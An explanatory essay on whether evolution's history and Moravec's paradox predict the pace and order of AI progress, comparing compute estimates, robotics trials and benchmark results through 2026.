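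operations per second = 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second

The last number depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The table applies the formula to the figures they give, rounded to powers of ten. The right-hand column multiplies by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year.

| How the simulation treats neurons | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second | Total operations |
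|---|---|---|---|
| in groups, ignoring most detail | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| singly, with a very simple model | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| with realistic electrical behaviour | 1 million | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| in many separate compartments | 10 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The top agrees with their inputs, but the bottom should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher. This correction supports their claim that even a century of progress in computer hardware would not be enough. The fastest computer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they assumed a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years. After a century, the fastest computer would perform about 10³¹, which just reaches the bottom of their published range but falls well short of 10³⁴.

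In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a report on biological anchors, which uses facts about brains and evolution to forecast when AI will transform the world. She took the typical animal to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

This is close to the corrected low end of the earlier estimate, although one calculation counts insects and the other worms. Both figures assume that a neuron takes very little computing to simulate, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, an unfinished draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, instead estimates how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could have supported at the efficiency of a human brain or body. Its upper limits are 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰.

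Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cotra's figure for evolution is 200 trillion times larger. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, a national effort spending $244 billion a year for three years might pay for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, which is still about 800 billion times smaller than Cotra's figure.

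Epoch AI also reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 20 years, but part of the growth comes from higher spending, which cannot keep multiplying for that long. Repeating evolution by brute force is therefore unrealistic in the near future, so the argument depends on how much of evolution's work engineers can avoid.

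### What engineers can skip and what evolution had free

Most of what evolution selected for had little to do with intelligence. The table below draws mainly on the differences that Shulman and Bostrom discuss.

| | Evolution | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| energy | had to produce a working metabolism | plug the machine in |
| reproduction | every animal had to grow and breed | copy a file |
| disease | endless contests between parasites and immune systems | no need for a biological immune system |
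| bad designs | the same lethal mutations arise again and again | can learn from a failure and avoid similar ones |
| selection | favours surviving offspring, so a costly brain may lose | can reward intelligence directly, with tests of rising difficulty |
| surroundings | a complete physical world, free of charge | must simulate a world or build robots |

Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation these shortcuts would save, but thought it might be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. Those reductions would bring Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations down to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶. A search of 10³⁶ operations would be two billion times the size of Grok 4's training run, while a home computer could finish 10¹⁶ in an afternoon. Cotra also allowed for better methods. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that her report let the requirement fall to 0.001 per cent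 of its 2020 level, a reduction of five orders of magnitude. Because the effect of the shortcuts is so uncertain, we can infer very little from the size of evolution's search about how much computing engineers will need.

Engineers building machine intelligence don't need to grow, feed or repair a body. But an animal's body also let it act on the world and learn from the results. Evolution did not have to simulate that world, and the computing estimates above include only brains. Nuño Sempere criticized Cotra for leaving out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to develop this criticism but found it difficult to make progress.

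The answer depends on how realistic the simulated world has to be, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose engineers used as much computing for the surroundings as for the brains, or 10²⁵ operations per second. Spread over Earth's surface of 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that gives 20 billion operations per second for each square metre. This might be enough for scenery like that of a video game, but probably not for the water swirling around every fin and the scents spreading through every patch of mud.

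Using robots would avoid the need to simulate physics, but robots can't run faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important stages of evolution with robots large enough to see might take millions of years. They also doubt that a realistic world is necessary and think an artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning could work better than the one our ancestors lived in. But if thinking grew out of the circuits for seeing and moving, as Barton and Barrett's work suggests, a system that never had to see or move might lack something that thinking needs.

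Engineers also have a resource that evolution never had, text written by people who already had human bodies, brains and culture. Developers who train language models on this text start from evolution's results and do not have to repeat its search. The evolutionary record cannot show how far such models can go without bodies.

### A genome too small for the wiring

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador raised a related point in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need

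10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Specifying every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Genes must therefore supply rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which, rather than a full wiring diagram. Zador argues that these rules account for much of what animals can do. A colt walks within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning. In his view, animals learn quickly because evolution has prepared their brains to learn the right things.

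Whatever evolution found must fit in the genome, which takes up less space than a film on a laptop, and that is somewhat encouraging for engineers. But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to find. These instructions also work only together with a growing body and its experience, which supply the rest of the detail in an adult brain.

Zador's argument also implies that training a language model is closer to evolution and learning combined than to a child's learning alone. A child starts with rules that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Because a network starts with random settings, its training has to supply a substitute for those rules as well as for what a child learns. So a model isn't necessarily a very poor learner just because it needs far more language than a child needs to learn to talk.

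### From apes to humans

Some people expect machines to improve suddenly because humans seem to have done so. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees within the last 0.2 per cent of the history of life. Our brains are three to four times as large as theirs but built on much the same plan. Yet people have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees use tools as simple as twigs to fish for termites. If such a small biological change had such large effects, a modest improvement to a machine at the level of an ape might take it past us. Shulman warns that AI may go from the level of a mouse or chimpanzee to that of a person with little notice.

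Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that chimpanzees are bad at making technology, doing science and building up a culture because evolution had never selected much for these abilities, not because such selection had failed. Once selection began to favour these abilities in our lineage, easy improvements were available and progress was quick. AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so they should find the easy improvements as they go. Christiano therefore expects machine abilities to rise more continuously, though possibly very fast.

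The human record partly supports him, since accumulated knowledge, not larger brains, explains the technical progress of the last 50,000 years. But a biological difference between humans and chimpanzees could still be important, because chimpanzees have barely begun to accumulate knowledge.

Christiano's reply is weaker if developers also neglect some abilities. They may train a system on one task, such as predicting text, and hope that other abilities follow. An ability that training does not directly reward could stay poor for years and then improve quickly once someone works on it. A machine that crossed the threshold for cumulative culture would not need 50,000 years to benefit, because it could read what people have already written.

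Recent AI progress fits gradual change better than a sudden leap. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) reviews Cotra's forecast and finds that progress since 2020 has mostly been smooth and measurable. The main exception is a speed-up around 2024, when developers began giving models more computing time to work on each answer. But smooth progress can still be fast, and a steady trend so far does not rule out a jump later.

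### Conclusions about pace

The evolutionary record shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and that a long enough search without foresight can find it at least once. This record and the existence of clever animals make some kinds of extreme difficulty less likely. This does not mean that success is near, because the second premise is only partly secure and the third depends on the skill of engineers. The short time between apes and humans also does not predict how long it will take to build machine intelligence.

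Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends a more modest use of such estimates, which is to set limits on AI timelines. Even as an outer limit, the figure for evolution assumes that evolution's success on Earth was not extraordinary luck, that simulating neurons takes little computation, and that simulating the surroundings adds little to the total.

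The history of Cotra's forecast shows that measurements of AI are more useful evidence than evolution's record. Her central date for human-level AI fell in the 2050s, which Alexander now considers too late. He traces most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would make each unit of computing about 1.3 times as effective every year. Later data put the figure near 3, and over six years that difference compounds to a factor of about 150. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. More careful neuron counts for extinct animals could not settle the dispute, because the rate at which algorithms improve has to be measured in AI itself.

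## The order in which machines have acquired skills

Moravec expected the oldest skills to be the hardest to reproduce in machines. If he was right, machines should have mastered recent human skills such as chess and mathematics before the ancient animal skills of seeing, walking and handling objects. AI's history is now long enough to test this prediction.

Machines did acquire some evolutionarily recent skills early or quickly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems instead of the original 50. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) finds that tests meant to challenge AI for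 years now do so for only months.

Robots have improved more unevenly. Brooks, who once held that reason is simple after movement has been achieved, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands skilfully, despite billions of dollars of investment.

### Running and walking

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, adds that no robot can yet reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing board. A running track is predictable, whereas a shirt may be inside out, with one sleeve trapped under a towel, and it changes shape whenever the robot picks it up.

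Athletic displays can also involve less perception than they seem to. *Inside the Robot Mind* describes a kung-fu show in which robots from the Chinese company Unitree replayed recorded human movements while a controller kept them upright. Balancing a two-legged machine through a spinning kick is an achievement, but the robots did not perceive an opponent or choose when to kick.

Engineers used to write rules for balance by hand, but many robots now learn to balance. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that one trained controller replaced 109,504 lines of code. Figure trained the controller on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and then by trial and error in simulation.

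Robots still don't walk as people do. The tendons in human legs store energy from one step and return it in the next. Brooks explains that humano
robots have stiff bodies and use powerful motors to correct each wobble, which makes them dangerous when they fall. Doubling a robot's height without changing its shape gives it 2³ = 8 times the mass, so its limbs carry about eight times the energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. Machines can walk and run well, but not yet safely in a crowded kitchen.

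### Housework

The tests below differ in how far we can trust them, because companies choose the tasks and conditions when they test their own robots.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ten household and industrial jobs in simulation, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models | best model completed 61 of 100 attempts |
| tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, September 2026 | Figure, the robot's maker | 56% of trials completed |
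| 24 hours of work in a Shanghai shop, 2026 | AgiBot, the robots' maker | 1,730 tasks by six robots |
| placing sheet metal for welding in a car factory, 2025 | BMW, the robot's user | over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours |

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes the Artificial Analysis test, the only independent one in the table. Nine language models wrote code to direct a virtual humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A separate program kept the humanoid balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested with the rooms and lighting changed.

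All nine models earned full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse, and the best one, GPT-6.2 Astra, also did very well at playing a toy piano. None got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, the models put five dishes in the rack. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a model managed to shelve a box, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after the testers had told them it was fragile.

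The models were general-purpose language models, so their failures don't show what a system built for robots can do. Figure's results are better evidence. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure trained its robots for each task elsewhere, collected no training data in the 30 homes, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these results come from the company and have not been independently reviewed.

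A success rate of 56 per cent is far too low for a dependable servant. Suppose making a bed takes ten steps, and a failure at any of them ruins the job. A robot that succeeds 56 per cent of the time gets each step right about 94 per cent of the time (0.56^(1/10)). To finish 99 per cent of beds, it would need to get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, which means cutting its errors per step more than fiftyfold. Robots that notice and correct their mistakes, as Figure says its robots can, could reach 99 per cent while making more errors.

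Greeting customers made up 683 of the 1,730 tasks in AgiBot's shop. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* reports that two of the six robots struggled. One, a cleaner, found a full rubbish bin in its path, strayed outside the shop and didn't find its way back. BMW's robot moved about 72 parts an hour, but a factory can deliver parts to the same place every time, and BMW put up extra barriers around the machine.

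Robots look more capable in demonstrations than in these trials. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a household robot on wheels that fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. The robot did this in a model flat, though its maker had begun testing 100 of the robots in real households.

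Independent comparisons of control programs on real robots are still scarce. In *RoboArena*, volunteers compare pairs of programs on their own robots, but *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that volunteers often did not finish their evaluations, and that one program near the top was ranked on the basis of few results.

### Hands and touch

Building hands is one of the oldest unsolved problems in robotics. By 1961 Heinrich Ernst had built a computer-controlled arm at MIT that stacked blocks. In the mid-1960s engineers developed grippers with two parallel fingers, which are still the most common robot hands. According to Brooks, no one has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

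Brooks thinks the missing ingredient is touch. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long, although she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

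He also argues that when machine learning transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language, people had already built ways of recording the relevant information for other people. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Cameras preserve the arrangement of a scene, and writing breaks language into symbols. Nobody has a comparable way of recording and replaying touch. A robot that learns from videos of hands gets data on how the fingers move but not on how hard they press.

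The roboticist Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, proposed fifteen tasks for humanoids that any eight-year-old could do. Brooks cited them in September 2025 as examples of skills robots lacked. Robots passed the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson had expected that robots would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. When he visited the company Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations.

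This is good evidence that vision can replace touch in some tasks where an expert thought it couldn't. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's main claim, which is about general dexterity. Each skill took hundreds of demonstrations by a person operating the robot, and a robot that can insert one key may still fail with a zip. Figure has also fitted touch sensors and cameras in its robot's hands, which it says make finer work possible, such as picking out single pills.

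Holson pointed out that a robot can fold towels with a simple pinching grip, a precision of 1 to 3 cm and no feeling in its fingers. Two of the three tasks in Figure's home trials involved arranging cloth, so the 56 per cent result may be a poor guide to work that depends on touch.

### Whether age predicts the order

The table compares the rough age of five skills in our lineage with the dates when machines became good at them.

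| Skill | Rough age | When machines became good at it |
|---|---|---|
| recognising objects by sight | over 500 million years | about 2012 |
| walking on legs | about 360 million years | 2000s to early 2020s, depending on the standard |
| handling objects with fingers | tens of millions of years | not by late 2026 |
| chess | about 1,500 years | 1997 |
| research-level mathematics | a few centuries | 2026 |

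The skills form ten pairs, and the prediction is that machines acquired first whichever skill in a pair humans or their ancestors acquired more recently. Two pairs can't be used to test this. Chess and mathematics are both products of culture, so neither counts as an old skill, and the order in which machines learned to see and walk depends on which robot we accept as a good walker. Of the other eight pairs, four contradict the prediction and four fit it, but three of the four that fit involve chess.

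The prediction fails worst on vision. Vision is the oldest skill in the table, but machines could recognise objects in photographs long before they could do research-level mathematics. A defender of Moravec could reply that naming the objects in a photograph is only a small part of seeing, and that robots still see too poorly to guide their hands. This is fair, but Moravec's own example of hard perception in the 1970s was a computer interpreting a single picture.

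Speech recognition also became practical within about the last 20 years. It is harder to classify because it involves both hearing, which is ancient, and speech, which is recent. It could count for or against the prediction, depending on whether we think hearing or speech made the task difficult.

Walking seems to contradict the prediction, since animals walked on land long before primates grasped branches. However, hominins began walking on two legs no more than about 7 million years ago. If upright walking is the relevant skill, it is more recent than grasping, and machines acquired it first, as predicted. But Boston Dynamics built four-legged robots for years before it introduced its humanoid in 2013, so it did not need to achieve the newer way of walking before the older one.

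The count would change if we chose other skills. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan's main criticism is that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find both kinds uninteresting, so they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

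Suppose there were 100 tasks of each of the four kinds: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Half of the tasks that are hard for people would be easy for machines, and so would half of those that are easy for people, so difficulty for people and difficulty for machines would be unrelated. But if we ignored the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both because they seem uninteresting, every remaining task that was hard for people would be easy for machines, and the paradox would appear to hold without exception.

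The objection is strong against the paradox as a rule about all tasks. It is weaker against the evolutionary version, which covers only skills that people have, so tasks that no one can do don't count against it. But the evolutionary version must still correctly predict the order in which machines acquire human skills, and for these five it does no better than chance.

Narayanan adds that the reasoning Moravec thought easy was narrow. Programs of the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks in a world with fixed rules but failed in real situations that called for common sense. Open-ended reasoning came much later than chess and also later than object recognition.

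### Better explanations of the order

The breakthrough in vision helps to explain why a skill's evolutionary age is such a poor predictor of when machines acquire it. Narayanan notes that researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the 1980s but only much later began to use graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. McCarthy's objection to Moravec, that the methods were missing, therefore seems to have been right in 1976. By the late 1980s most of the methods existed, and much of the remaining problem was a shortage of computing power.

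Modern methods also need examples, which are far more plentiful for some skills than for others. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Patel says that Meta's language model Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A person reading five tokens a second without a break would need about 95,000 years to read them all. By contrast, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours (less than 17 days) of data from the type of mobile robot it was testing.

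Physical Intelligence measured the effect of data by leaving out one source at a time. Its full system followed instructions 94 per cent of the time in conditions unlike those in its training. The rate fell to 80 per cent without web data, and to 33 per cent without data that other robots had collected in many different places. The company Figure reports a similar effect from its dataset of human behaviour. A model with the same task training but without that dataset succeeded only 9 per cent of the time in unfamiliar homes. Both companies tested their own systems, but a comparison that changes only the data is more convincing than a demonstration.

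Simulation can supply experience that nobody has recorded. *Simulation and Human Mocap* notes that a real robot can collect at most 24 hours of data a day. In the same day, a thousand simulated robots running at ten times normal speed would collect about 27 years' worth. Simulation works well for walking, because engineers can simulate stiff legs on firm ground fairly accurately and a program can easily check how far the robot got before it fell. Cloth and the small forces between a finger and a wet plate are much harder to simulate.

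Automatic scoring also helps machines acquire thinking skills. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, and a computer can check many mathematical answers. Narayanan suggests that legal reasoning is harder to improve because a program can't write millions of arguments and immediately get each one scored for quality.

Hardware seems to be only part of the problem with robot hands. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by a group called Robocurve, in which GPT-6 Astra or one of its successors directed real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. With new software for sending commands, the same model and arms succeeded in all 10, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. If the software had made no difference, there would have been only a 1.6 per cent chance that all five failures fell among the original ten attempts.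 Market Business News reports that owners of a home robot called NEO can book a remote expert to supervise difficult tasks. If a person can do a chore through a robot's body but the robot can't do it alone, the robot is limited by its control rather than its hardware.

Narayanan's explanation, that researchers' interests determine what looks easy, doesn't account for the failure with robot hands, because researchers have been working on them for more than 65 years.

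| Skill | Age | Recorded examples | Can a program score attempts? | Needs fine touch | Machines by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| research mathematics | recent | many | often | no | very good |
| naming objects in photographs | old | many | yes, with labels | no | very good |
| running on a track | old | few | yes | no | very good |
| legal argument | recent | many | poorly | no | disputed |
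| loading a dishwasher | old use of hands | few | in part | yes | poor |

The results in these five cases best fit the explanation based on whether a program can score attempts, and they fit the one based on the skill's age poorly. Five hand-picked cases can't show which explanation is right, for the reason Narayanan gives, and the explanations overlap. For example, a shortage of touch sensors also means a shortage of touch data.

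A skill's evolutionary age may still matter indirectly. People write down how they solve equations because they have to think about it, but they adjust their grip on a slipping cup without noticing, so old skills are often missing from the text that language models learn from. Seeing is an exception, since people took and labelled millions of photographs for their own purposes. If this is right, an old skill should become easier for machines to learn once somebody collects the missing examples.

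Companies are now trying to do that. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that more than 44,000 people a week send the company videos of everyday activities, and that it processes 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, Figure would collect 43,200 hours a day, as much as 1,800 robots would record working around the clock. If Brooks is right, more video will help with towels and toys but much less with jobs that depend on touch.

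### Whether machines should learn as animals do

Karpathy thinks animals are a poor model for AI because engineers can't repeat evolution. He told Patel that evolution gives animals a head start. His example, much like Zador's colt, is a newborn zebra that runs after its mother within minutes. Language models get their head start by imitating text from the internet, a process he calls "crappy evolution" and which he says produces ghosts rather than animals.

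Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a way of learning, whereas training on text gives a model knowledge. Karpathy replied that training gives a model both, because it also has to develop general methods for finding and continuing patterns to predict text well. He would like to keep those methods and remove much of the knowledge.

The results of 2026 fit his description quite well. Models trained on text became excellent at mathematics without bodies, but they could not load a dishwasher, because text doesn't contain the kind of physical ability a zebra inherits through evolution. Figure's improvement with videos of people suggests that imitation can also supply part of that ability.

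Richard Sutton takes nearly the opposite view. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a summary of his September 2025 interview with Patel, reports his view that even human infants learn mostly by trying things and observing what happens, with imitation secondary. He believes that understanding a squirrel's intelligence would take us "almost all the way" to human-level AI, which is close to Brooks's claim of 1987. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also argues that machines should learn how the physical world works by observing it, as young animals do.

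Machines' success in mathematics counts against the idea that they must match a squirrel before they can reason. Sutton could reply that solving problems is not enough, since a squirrel keeps learning from its own experience all its life. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this. The robot that left AgiBot's shop after encountering a full bin shows why continued learning would be useful. That case doesn't show that learning from scratch is better than starting with human data, and Figure's comparison suggests the opposite.

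Brooks writes that the success of language models astonished him and most other researchers, because they had expected a machine to need experience of the world to use language well. Etzioni's old reply to Brooks, that AI research doesn't need robots, now looks right about many kinds of reasoning. But because these models learn from people who have bodies, they don't show that reasoning could have developed without bodies.

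### Digital and physical progress at different speeds

Predictions about robots differ widely. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called what remained "a few-years-away problem". Scientific American contrasts this with Brooks's estimate that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Both men have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells technology to robot makers and Brooks's company builds warehouse robots on wheels. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco company is already betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service.

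The trials don't fully support either man. The robots succeeded in more than half of the trials in unfamiliar homes, which is more than Brooks's essay would lead us to expect. But unfinished jobs and broken dishes matter more than mistakes in a draft, which a person can undo by pressing a key. Robots must also pass safety tests, and companies have to build and repair each one, whereas they can copy a program instantly.

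Narayanan warns against assuming that robots will therefore improve slowly. Computer vision looked like a hard problem until about 2012, when results improved suddenly, and robotics could have a similar breakthrough. He expects the effects of such a breakthrough to arrive gradually, because new technology takes a long time to spread. Waymo, for example, began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

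Digital progress can also speed up physical progress. In the Artificial Analysis test, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 29.1 to 57.5 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The scores include partial credit and don't mean that the models learned to grasp, but they show that newer general-purpose models can be much better at directing a body. Epoch AI expects robots to rely increasingly on such models to decide what to do and keep track of a plan, and Figure already uses OpenAI's models for this.

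### If AI research needs little embodiment

AI researchers spend much of their time reading, writing code and running experiments on computers. If machines can do this work without good hands, they could begin to automate AI research before they can clean a house. Better AI would then help produce still better AI, and digital abilities could pull much further ahead of physical ones. Robots might catch up later, using software that machines had improved.

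This seems possible because mathematics and programming, two of the skills the work requires, need no body, and a program can score many AI experiments automatically. In a small example of the feedback, OpenAI's programming system Codex helped develop Robocurve's new control tools, which made a model much better at directing real robot arms.

Narayanan doubts that research as a whole will follow. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was still far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as science. The later success in mathematics weakens his general scepticism, but it fits his view that AI improves fastest where a program can check the result, because those problems had definite answers. Choosing a worthwhile question is harder to score, and a new idea may take a large experiment to test. A lack of good tests, rather than a lack of bodies, would then slow AI's progress in research.

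AI research also depends on chips, power stations and data centres, which people have to build. If AI does a share *p* of the total work *k* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If 90 per cent of the work goes ten times as fast, the whole process goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if that 90 per cent took no time, the whole process could go at most ten times as fast, because the other tenth would still take as long as before. Nobody knows what share of AI progress depends on physical work, and the share could change as researchers learn to get more from the chips they have. Some of the physical work doesn't need human-like dexterity. Factories around the world already use about five million industrial robots, and most of them follow fixed routines or a human operator's commands.
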